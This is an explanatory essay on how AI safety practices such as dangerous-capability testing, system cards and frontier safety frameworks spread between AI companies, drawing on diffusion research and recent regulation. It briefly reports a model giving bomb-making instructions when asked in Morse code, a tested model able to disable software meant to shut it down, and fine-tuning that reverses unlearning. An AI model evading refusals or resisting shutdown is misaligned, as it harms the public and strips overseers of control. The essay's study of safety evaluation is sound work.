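# How safety practices spread or stall across AI research collaboration networks

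## What counts as a safety practice, and what it means for one to spread

A safety practice is a repeatable way of lowering the risk from AI systems. Engineers who find and fix a flaw in one model have made that model safer. They have a practice once they check every model they build for that kind of flaw, using a method others could follow. Diffusion is the spread of a practice from one group to others. It matters in AI because companies in North America, Europe and Asia all build highly capable models, and a method for making such models safer has little effect if only its inventors use it.

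Dangerous-capability testing before release is a good example of a safety practice. Testers try to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, lists what they look for: knowledge useful for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; skill at psychological manipulation; and the ability to do AI research or act autonomously. Testers need to do more than ask outright, because a model that refuses a plain question may still answer a disguised one. One system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, and the *Consensus* acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given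 harmful capability.

Another practice is publishing a system card (or "model card"), in which the developer describes how it trained a model, what its tests found before release and what the model's limits are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence, describes such cards as common practice. But they can mislead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, warns about developers who give results only for models with safeguards in place. Those results understate how dangerous a model would be if someone got around its safeguards.

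In outside review, people who do not work for the developer test the model or check the developer's tests. How much they can do depends on what the company shares. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a range of disclosure, from unsupported claims about internal tests to full transcripts. Transcripts can let a reviewer catch a faulty method, but they may also contain hazardous information. Outside reviews happen in China as well as in the West. In October 2026, a Chinese AI-safety group published tests of the latest model from the start-up DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the group found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, but the model could still disable software intended to shut it down.

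### The organisations involved

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, covers nine companies at or near that level. Five are American or American-owned (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai), and one is French (Mistral).

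Some companies, called open-weight developers, let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This limits which safety practices they can use, because once people have the weights, the developer can't withdraw access or watch for misuse. In *International AI Safety Report*, an update to the same survey, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) add that users can reverse "unlearning", a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, by training the model further on fewer than 100 examples. They also find that methods pass in both directions between open-weight developers and those that keep their weights private.

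University researchers invent many of the tests and train many of the people who later run them. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, draws on Stanford's HELM benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions, to compare companies. Non-profit evaluators do some of the outside review. METR, in California, tests what models can do on their own, and SaferAI rates companies' safety policies. Government AI institutes test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own trials of cyber, chemical and biological skills, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that models went from completing under 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to over 40%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to work on safety together.

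### Five stages of adoption

"Company X has adopted dangerous-capability testing" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about whether practices spread comes from running them together. It helps to separate five stages:

1. **Heard of.** People in the organisation know that the practice exists and roughly what it involves.
2. **Announced.** The organisation declares in public that it will follow the practice.
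3. **Written into policy.** A standing document sets out who will do what, and when.
4. **Carried out.** Staff do the work on actual models.
5. **Kept when it is costly.** Staff go on doing it, and managers act on the results, even if that means a late launch or lost sales.

An organisation adopts a practice on paper when it announces it or writes it down, and in use when it carries it out even though doing so takes resources or conflicts with other goals. A routine test counts as use because it takes staff time and computing power, but a company's response to a test result that threatens a product launch reveals much more about the company. Organisations do not always go through the stages in order. A laboratory may run tests for years before anyone drafts a policy, and a company can return to an earlier stage.

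The main policy document among AI companies is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer publishes how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework consists largely of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security and restrict access. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework by November 2025.

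### Dangerous-capability testing through the stages

By 2025 dangerous-capability testing was familiar enough that the *Consensus* described some of the research on it as an area of mutual interest, where competitors could gain from working together. Seven companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would "red-team" their models, which means having people attack a system as an adversary would. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories agreed to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities, autonomous behaviour, risks to society and national security. If announcements counted as adoption, all 16 companies would have adopted the practice.

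Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept their promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and went through hundreds of documents that the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The search was not exhaustive, in large part because companies often retire documents or bury them deep in their websites. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had met the item. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for red-teaming that covered every promised risk area. The average score across all 30 items was 53%.

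So the same practice, among the same companies, has either 16 adopters or two, depending on how one counts. Neither figure is the number of companies that actually test. A company would get no point on this item if it probed its model hard for cyber skills but never looked at biology, or if it tested for everything but kept the results private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies can also earn points too easily. On watermarking, which means marking AI-made images and sound so that people can identify them, 14 of the 16 companies got full marks, many of them because they made no image or audio models. The scores for full-coverage red-teaming show only that at least two companies had done it by the end of 2024, and that the search found no proof that the others had.

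A company's written safety policy may not provide for outside testing, and the company may not follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that committed to building detailed dangerous-capability tests before deploying "frontier coding models", but whose framework does not mention anyone outside the company running or repeating them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control over its systems.

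How widely a practice appears to have spread also depends on whether we count companies or releases. In a count of companies, a developer that tests one model in ten is an adopter. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a count of releases by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch day. The count included every kind of safety test, and the companies may have run tests privately. Even so, outsiders trying to judge whether a launch is wise can't use results that appear only afterward.

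Staff can also run tests that have no effect on the company's decisions. The Future of Life Institute complained in its recommendations to xAI that no procedure linked a dangerous test result to the decision whether to release the model. The institute grades risk assessment on what companies have done, not what they have promised, and in July 2026 no company got more than a C+. It relies mostly on what companies disclose, so a low grade may partly reflect secrecy.

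Evidence on the costly stage is thinner and more mixed. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. The safeguards took money and effort, but the launches went ahead. Pausing would cost far more. Several developers had pledged to pause if their models approached set danger thresholds. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped those pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were still running some of the better tests in the industry, according to the institute, so a survey that covered only testing would have missed the retreat.

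Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 until 9 July to allow time for assessments of its capabilities, and at first offered the model only to "trusted partners". The US government had requested the limited release, so the episode is poor evidence of what OpenAI would have done on its own.

### What a collaboration network leaves out

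To study how practices spread, researchers often start with a collaboration network, a map in which each point is a researcher, or sometimes a whole organisation, and a line joins any two that have worked together. The easiest kind to draw is a co-authorship network, where each line represents a joint paper, because papers list their authors. Such a map shows whether the safety staff of two companies are linked at all, how many steps separate them, and who connects groups that otherwise have few ties.

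A co-authorship map misses many of the ways practices spread. When a tester moves to a rival company, she takes her know-how with her, but no link appears on the map until she publishes with her new colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for risk assessment, which is a close working tie even if it never leads to a joint paper. Software can spread without any contact between researchers, since anyone can download a public benchmark and run it. The gaps are probably largest for dangerous-capability testing. Techniques for drawing more dangerous behaviour out of a model can be sensitive to share, as the *Consensus* makes clear, and people who develop them have good reason not to publish them.

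Some of the lines on the map also mean very little. A paper with 100 authors produces 4,950 of them, many between people who have never spoken. Even a line between two researchers who worked together shows only that one could have told the other about a practice. It takes other evidence to show whether the second researcher's employer then announced the practice, put it into use or kept using it.

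### Three views of what carries a practice

One view is that practices spread through people who work closely together, because much of the skill is hard to write down and several kinds of closeness help people pass it on. Another is that they spread when a body that can withhold something, such as money, publication or permission to sell, requires them. A third is that they spread mainly through competition and reputation, because no company wants to look more careless than its rivals. Critics of this third view reply that the same rivalry weakens safety practices.

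These views differ on questions that evidence can address. Can a company learn dangerous-capability testing from a published document, or does it have to hire someone who has done it? Will a company keep testing voluntarily when a rival is about to launch first? Does comparison with rivals make careless companies more careful, or careful companies less so?

Much of the evidence fits more than one explanation. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Members might score higher because they learn from one another. It could equally be because they are large and prominent, so governments press them harder and they have more reputation to lose, or because companies that already took safety seriously were the ones that joined. The July 2026 index also supports more than one view.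 Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, as those who emphasize reputation would expect, though he is not a neutral source. But the same index records companies making their pause pledges depend on what competitors do, as critics of competition would predict. To distinguish these views, we need cases where one channel operates and the others are largely absent, such as colleagues sharing a method that nobody requires, or a journal imposing a rule on authors who have never met.

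## The view that practices travel through close working ties

People who think that safety practices spread mainly between close colleagues argue that someone who has run a difficult procedure many times knows more about it than she could write down, and that newcomers pick up most of that by working beside her. If testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is skilled work like this, a published method gives only the outline, and the practice spreads when people change jobs, visit each other or work on a project together. On this view, a company that wants to test well should hire someone who has done it, and a government that wants testing to spread should pay for secondments, in which staff work temporarily at another organisation, before it pays for guidelines.

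### What the laser builders could not learn from paper

The best-known evidence comes from physics. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser, and British laboratories tried to copy it. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists who had tried for *The TEA Set* (1974). He found no team that had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had been in touch with people who had a working laser, and consulting a go-between who had never built one did not help. Some of the people with working lasers were rivals, who answered their visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more.

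One of the missing details, which Collins later described, was that the electrical leads to the laser's electrodes had to be short. Someone who copied a working machine would make them short without thinking about it, whereas someone who worked from a circuit diagram might lay the parts out neatly, with long leads, and end up with a device that never fired. Early builders could not have written this down because they did not know that the length mattered.

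Know-how like this is tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi described as knowledge that "cannot be put into words". According to Hoekman and Frenken's *Proximity and Stratification in European Scientific Research Collaboration Networks* (2014), scientists acquire it by spending time together, in anything from a short visit to a near-apprenticeship.

Some AI safety practices require little tacit knowledge. A company can model its system card on other companies' cards, draft a safety framework from the dozen or so already published, or download a public benchmark and run it. Dangerous-capability testing requires much more. Testers have to find the prompts and tools that bring out everything a model can do. When the model fails a task, they have to judge whether it lacks the ability or they set up the task badly. An experienced tester may sense that a failure looks wrong but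 struggle to state the rule she is using.

Mistakes in copying a capability test are harder to notice than mistakes in copying a laser. A badly built laser does not fire, so its builder knows that something is missing. A badly run capability test finds nothing dangerous, which is also the result of a good test on a harmless model. A company that copies the written procedure without the skill to run it may therefore never discover the problem.

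Software reduces the need for close ties, because programmers can build some of their know-how into a tool that other people can run without fully understanding it. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Users still have to decide which dangers to look for and when to distrust a result.

### Five kinds of closeness

In *Proximity and Innovation*, the economic geographer Boschma (2005) distinguished five kinds of proximity that help organisations learn from each other, of which physical closeness is only one. He argued that too much of any kind can lead to lock-in, where a closely tied group closes itself off from outsiders and stops learning from them.

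Cognitive proximity is the overlap between what two parties know. They cannot understand each other if they share too little knowledge. For example, an engineer who has never heard of certain laboratory steps cannot understand a biologist's advice about which of them are hard to get right. Parties whose knowledge overlaps too much have nothing new to tell each other, and routines that used to work stop them from noticing better ones. Rivals with overlapping knowledge also have reason to be secretive, because each can make full use of anything that leaks from the other.

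Organisational proximity is the degree to which two parties belong to the same organisational arrangement. Strangers trading in a market have almost none, partners in a joint venture have some, and departments under one boss have a great deal. This proximity gives the parties control over shared work, so neither can easily exploit the other. But strict hierarchies are slow and give staff little reason to propose anything new. Boschma preferred "loosely coupled" systems, in which fairly independent units work under light central coordination.

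Social proximity is trust between particular people, based on friendship, kinship or past work together. It makes tacit knowledge easier to pass on. But it can also lead loyal friends to underestimate how much others will take advantage of them, and to shut out newcomers with better ideas.

Institutional proximity means sharing laws, norms and habits, and often a language. Two companies that rely on the same contract law and idea of fair dealing risk less by cooperating. The drawback is that laws and habits depend on one another, so changing one unsettles the rest, and powerful organisations resist changes that threaten their interests.

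Geographical proximity means only physical closeness, which makes it easier to meet. Boschma doubted that nearness alone ever hurts learning. Learning suffers when a region also closes itself off and neighbours come to think alike.

His central claim was that being in the same place is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning. It is not necessary because other kinds of closeness can replace it. He cited research projects in which partners passed tacit knowledge over long distances, helped by shared expertise, a clear division of tasks and a strong central authority. They still had to meet in person, but occasional travel was enough. Nor is it sufficient, since multinational companies regularly open a plant in a region to tap its expertise, then find they cannot join the personal networks through which that expertise circulates. Only cognitive proximity seemed indispensable to him, because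 people have to understand knowledge to absorb it.

Working together also makes partners closer. In *Proximity and Innovation*, a follow-up with the same main title, Balland, Boschma and Frenken (2015) named a process for each kind of closeness. Partners' knowledge converges (learning), their organisations combine some activities (integration), they develop common rules and expectations (institutionalisation), and some move nearer to each other (agglomeration). Working relationships also become personal ones that outlast the project (decoupling, a word other researchers use for keeping a policy only for show). The personal ties formed in a single joint project between two AI companies might therefore matter more than its results, because staff may still feel free to call each other five years later. Hoekman and Frenken likewise expect researchers who have worked together before to need less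 time face to face, because they already trust each other and share a frame of reference.

### An illustration: OpenAI and Anthropic

The table gives OpenAI and Anthropic a score from 0 (distant) to 3 (very close) on each kind. The scores are rough judgements meant only to illustrate the method.

| Kind of proximity | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 3 | Both train large language models and test them for similar dangers |
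| Organisational | 1 | They are separate, competing companies with a loose link through the Frontier Model Forum |
| Social | 2 | Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and staff on both sides know each other, though some parted on poor terms |
| Institutional | 3 | Both work under US federal and Californian law and share many research norms |
| Geographical | 3 | Both have their headquarters in San Francisco |

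Adding these scores together would be a mistake, because a pair with no common knowledge could score 12 out of 15 and still learn nothing from each other, while a low organisational score may do no harm if friendships make up for it. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the theory predicts that a testing method could pass between them quickly once somebody decided to share it. It also predicts reluctance to share, because the two are rivals and each could immediately use the other's methods. If DeepSeek took Anthropic's place, the cognitive score would stay high and the other four would drop sharply. DeepSeek's engineers could understand an OpenAI method but would have few contacts at OpenAI to ask about it.

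### How much harm lock-in does

Several studies support the idea that people can be too close to learn from each other. *Coevolution of Innovative Ties, Proximity, and Competencies*, a review of research on business networks, reports that the results of research projects improve as the partners' knowledge overlaps more, up to a point, and then get worse. It also describes a "proximity paradox" in the aviation industry, where companies tended to form alliances with partners close to them, even though overlapping knowledge made those alliances less innovative.

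*Personal and social proximity empowering collaborations* (Ooms, Werker and Caniëls, 2018) summarises a study of glassmakers in Murano, near Venice, in which Leszczyńska and Khachlouf found that ties between similar firms rested on shared knowledge and networks and led to little or no innovative learning. Firms did learn new things through ties up and down the supply chain, which rested on individuals who got on well.

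These studies measured innovation, not the copying of existing practices. Overlapping knowledge should help a company copy another's test, since there is less to explain. Lock-in becomes dangerous when the shared practice has a flaw. If most testers trained in the same few groups, they may all overlook the same kinds of disguised question, and comparing results with one another would reassure them without revealing the gap.

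### Measuring the pull of distance

If tacit knowledge matters and people pass it on in person, researchers should work together less the farther apart they are. Geographers test this with a "gravity" model, named after Newton's law, in which the attraction between two bodies grows with their masses and falls with the distance between them. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, used a version that can be written as follows:

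$$J_{ij} = k \times P_{ij} \times \frac{(N_i \times T_i) \times (N_j \times T_j)}{D_{ij}^{\beta}}$$

$J_{ij}$ is the expected number of joint papers between city $i$ and city $j$. The "masses" $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the number of papers each city publishes, adjusted by $T_i$ and $T_j$, each city's general tendency to collaborate. $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the cities, and the exponent $\beta$ determines how steeply collaboration falls as distance grows. $P_{ij}$ is any extra preference for, or reluctance about, collaboration between the two cities' countries. The constant $k$ sets the overall level.

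Wu and colleagues drew on 39.35 million papers from 2000 to 2022 and fitted the model to the largest tenth of their cities. Averaged across fields, $\beta$ for international collaboration rose from 0.37 to 0.48. All else equal, cities ten times as far apart would have about 57% fewer joint papers at the earlier value and 67% fewer at the later one. Distance came to matter more even though flights got cheaper and video calls improved over those two decades. For citations, $\beta$ never exceeded about 0.02, so a tenfold increase in distance reduces citations by less than 5%. Scientists read and cite work from anywhere, but they still write papers mostly with people nearby. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this may be because scientists need to exchange tacit knowledge in person.

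European evidence is more mixed. Hoekman, Frenken and Tijssen (2010), in *Research collaboration at a distance*, examined joint papers between 313 regions in 33 countries from 2000 to 2007. Regional, national and language borders became less of an obstacle over the period, but physical distance mattered as much at the end as at the beginning. *Collaboration, Integration, and Thematic Exploration in European Framework Programmes* (2026) fitted a gravity model to joint projects under nine successive EU research programmes and found that distance had practically stopped mattering in the later ones. The funding rules are a likely reason, because the EU funds these projects only if the partners come from several member states. A funder can evidently create working ties that would not have formed otherwise.

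The type of organisation matters too. *Death of Distance in Science* (Frenken, Hoekman and colleagues, 2009) looked at travel times between Dutch regions. In the physical sciences, including information technology, longer journeys had no significant effect on collaboration between universities, but they reduced most collaboration between universities and companies or government bodies. The study's explanation is that universities share more knowledge that is already written down, and have similar goals. That is a bad sign for AI safety testing, much of which takes place between companies and government institutes.

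*Proximity Matters* (Toobaee, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2024) analysed 45,738 AI publications from the first two decades of the century. A 10% increase in the distance between two researchers was associated with a 3–7% lower chance that they would write a paper together. Having co-authors in common raised that chance, most of all when the two were far apart. An introduction from a shared colleague can apparently make up for some of the distance.

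All of these studies count papers or projects, so they show where working ties form and not what passed along them.

### When one contact is not enough

A drawback of close ties is that close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news. The sociologist Mark Granovetter pointed this out in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973). Among people he surveyed in a Boston suburb who had found jobs through contacts, only about one in six often saw the person who had told them about the job, and the rest saw that person occasionally or rarely. He reasoned that acquaintances are useful because they move in other circles, and that the single tie joining two separate groups is nearly always a weak one. If the same is true of safety practices, a few casual contacts between companies could do more to spread them than a tight community of friends.

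Damon Centola and Michael Macy (2007) argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* that ties between distant groups spread news but fail to spread many kinds of behaviour. A single acquaintance can tell someone about a job, but people usually want encouragement from several contacts before they do something demanding, risky or unfamiliar, because each further adopter makes it look more credible and acceptable. Centola and Macy called this complex contagion.

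A network of seven people shows the difference. A, B and C work at one laboratory, and E, F and G work at another. Colleagues at each laboratory all know each other. D is a broker who knows B and C at the first laboratory and E at the second. A and B begin using a new safety test.

| Round | If one contact is enough | If it takes two contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A and B use the test | A and B use the test |
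| 1 | C and D adopt it | C adopts it |
| 2 | E adopts it | D adopts it |
| 3 | F and G adopt it | Nobody adopts it |

With a threshold of one, the practice reaches everyone in three rounds, crossing between the laboratories only through D. With a threshold of two, D adopts it after hearing from both B and C, but it then stops because D is E's only contact who uses it. If E also knew C, E would adopt it, but F and G would still have only one contact each who used the test. If D knew F as well, the practice would reach the whole second laboratory by round five, with E adopting it first, then F after hearing from D and E, and finally G. A practice that takes more effort to adopt therefore needs a wide bridge, meaning several overlapping ties, to spread between laboratories.

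Centola (2010) tested this with volunteers in an online health community. He placed some in clustered networks, where a person's contacts also knew each other, and others in networks with random ties. About 54% of people in the clustered networks joined a health forum, compared with 38% in the random ones. The experiment supports the mechanism, but joining a free forum is a far smaller step than delaying a product launch, so the result doesn't show how many contacts an AI company would need.

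Both theories could be right about different stages of adoption. A single acquaintance can tell a company that a test exists. Its engineers may need encouragement from several people they respect to run the test every time under deadline pressure, and they need someone with the skill to teach them to run it well. Boschma cites Morten Hansen's finding that strong ties between a company's units carried complex knowledge better than weak ones. A conference conversation might spread awareness through the whole industry without changing practice much.

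The seven-person example leaves out authority. If E ran the second laboratory, D would need to persuade only E, who could then order F and G to use the test. Thresholds are therefore a better description of colleagues who decide for themselves than of employees whose managers decide for them.

### Did friends persuade each other, or were they alike already?

Suppose two friends at different AI companies both insist on biological-risk tests before every release. One may have persuaded the other. They may also have become friends because they already shared the same worries, or a regulator may have pressed both their employers to run the tests. A map of who knows whom would look the same in all three cases. The high scores of Frontier Model Forum members on the White House commitments could likewise reflect influence among members, concerns they already shared, or outside pressure.

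There is good reason to suspect that researchers are often similar before they work together. Toobaee and colleagues found that the best predictor of a future joint paper was how closely two researchers' topics already matched, ahead of distance, nationality and shared co-authors. Ooms and colleagues distinguish belonging to the same network from liking someone, and cite research by Casciaro and Lobo in which professionals chose partners they liked and paid almost no attention to competence. If safety-minded researchers like each other's company, they will form a close group with similar habits even if none of them changes another's mind.

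Network studies can greatly overestimate how much people influence each other. Sinan Aral and colleagues (2009) followed the spread of a mobile app among 27 million users of an instant-messaging service. Users whose friends had the app were much more likely to adopt it, but most of the apparent effect disappeared when the researchers compared them with similar users whose friends did not have it. Simpler methods had overestimated the friends' influence by 300% to 700%. Safety practices may spread differently from a phone app, but inferring influence from a network map still requires a comparison of this kind.

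Job moves offer a better test, because the surroundings change while the person stays the same. Wu and colleagues identified 8,179 scientists who had moved abroad once, and matched each with scientists who had not moved but had started publishing in the same year and had similar records. Before the move, the migrants' collaborations resembled those of their matches in the country they would leave. Afterwards, they worked far less with colleagues there, while their work with colleagues in the new country kept rising. Surroundings therefore affect whom people work with, beyond their lasting preferences. But scientists choose where to go, and some may have moved because they already planned to work with people there.

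That problem is worse for AI safety staff. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned, publicly criticized the company's priorities, and joined Anthropic, which already shared many of his concerns. Any similarity between his views and Anthropic's later practices would be weak evidence that he brought those practices with him. Testers who change employers because of a layoff or a family move would be a much better sample. If their new companies adopted their old companies' testing methods, and similar companies that hired no such testers did not, the change would be hard to attribute to shared beliefs.

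## The view that practices spread when someone can require them

Many safety practices cost the company that uses them and mostly benefit everyone else, so a company may understand a practice and still skip it. A tester who changes jobs can show her new employer how to search a model for dangerous abilities, but she cannot make the company pay for the search or delay a launch because of what it finds. On this view, practices like this spread only when a gatekeeper, a body with something to withhold, demands them. The gatekeepers for university scientists are funders and journals, and those for AI companies are mainly regulators.

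### Why example may not be enough

Suppose two rival companies each have a model ready for release, and each could spend an extra month testing whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon. In this invented example, a month's delay costs a company $15 million in postponed sales, plus $35 million in lost customers if the rival launches on time. The testing prevents $400 million in expected harm to the public, but the company itself would have borne only $10 million of that, through lawsuits and lost trust.

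| Gain or loss to the company ($ million) | Rival launches on time | Rival delays |
|---|---|---|
| Company launches on time | 0 | +35 |
| Company delays and tests | −40 | −5 |

The company is $40 million better off launching on time, whatever its rival does. If the rival sets a good example by delaying, the company simply has more customers to win. A rule that bound both companies would cost each $5 million, so both might sincerely support one, but each would still gain $40 million by breaking it. If the regulator caught one breach in four, the fine would have to exceed $160 million to make breaking the rule unprofitable.

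A company with more reputation to lose has more reason to test voluntarily, and some companies do. But the history of frontier safety frameworks fits the argument fairly well. Most companies with a framework published one before any law required it, and writing a document takes little effort. Their pledges to pause were harder to keep, and several companies later weakened or dropped them.

State legislators made a similar argument in the findings that open the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. They credited the major developers with voluntarily making frameworks an industry best practice, but found that not all developers were giving consistent and sufficient information. They concluded that disclosure had to be mandatory.

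### Three pressures toward similarity

Organisations also grow alike for reasons other than law. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures: coercive, mimetic and normative.

Coercive pressure comes from organisations that others depend on, especially governments, and includes informal persuasion as well as legal orders. For instance, a company that wants to sell an advanced model in the European Union must assess the severe risks the model poses.

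Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who don't know what works copy an organisation that seems to be doing well. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, both with the same basic if-then design. Nobody had evidence about which design was best, so copying was reasonable. Copying was probably not the only cause, since the British government had been asking companies for their safety policies.

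Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn similar ideas of good work and take them to their employers. The evaluators at METR published a free template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), that any developer can adapt. METR cannot punish a company for ignoring the template, but based it mainly on the EU's rules and partly on common elements of companies' existing policies. A developer who follows this professional advice is therefore also adopting EU requirements and other companies' practices.

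DiMaggio and Powell thought that organisations could grow alike without getting better at their work, because a structure can spread by making the organisations that adopt it look legitimate. A gatekeeper may therefore find it much easier to get an AI safety practice adopted on paper than to get it used.

### The rules in December 2026

Four sets of rules now act as gatekeepers for frontier developers.

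| Rule and status | Who it covers | What they must do | What they must publish | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, safety and security chapter.** Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market | Write and follow a framework, assess and reduce severe risks before release, report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Summaries of the framework and of each model's risk report, but only where this helps to assess or reduce risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
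| **California SB 53.** In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Write and follow a framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | The framework, and a report with each new model | $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act.** Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
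| **Illinois SB 315.** Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same thresholds as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | As in California, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted copy | Same as New York |

The European rules consist of a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary Code that companies can sign to show compliance. The Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company that doesn't sign the Code must satisfy the Act by other means, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and xAI have accepted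 the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of the four. Signatories define tiers of risk, list the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of this framework. At least once a year, they check whether they have followed it and record any lapses and the reasons for them. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten.

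The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

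California's law became the template for the other two states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's and California's requirements for frameworks and model reports as identical. An earlier, stricter version of New York's act required a yearly independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explained, but the final version does not. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

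Illinois revived the idea four months later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to retest the models.

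The maximum fines differ greatly. In New York and Illinois, the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is negligible for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. Such a company takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The European maximum of 3 percent of revenue would cost it $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. Only that fine would have changed the decision in the example of the two rivals. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not safety.

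### Who the rules miss

The rules mostly don't cover universities. New York exempts its accredited colleges when they do academic research, and the EU's Act excludes models that developers build and use solely for science. Few universities could afford to train a model above the thresholds anyway. But a university laboratory could build a small, specialised biology model with dangerous uses, and none of the four rules would normally require the laboratory to test it.

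Smaller companies have lighter duties. In the three states, a developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold must publish basic facts about each model and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. A developer below the computing threshold has none of these duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold now, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

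Computing power is also a rough guide to what a model can do. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of training text). DeepSeek's V3, a leading open-weight model when it came out in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

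That is about a thirtieth of the threshold in the American laws and a third of the European one, so an efficient developer can build a strong model and stay below both.

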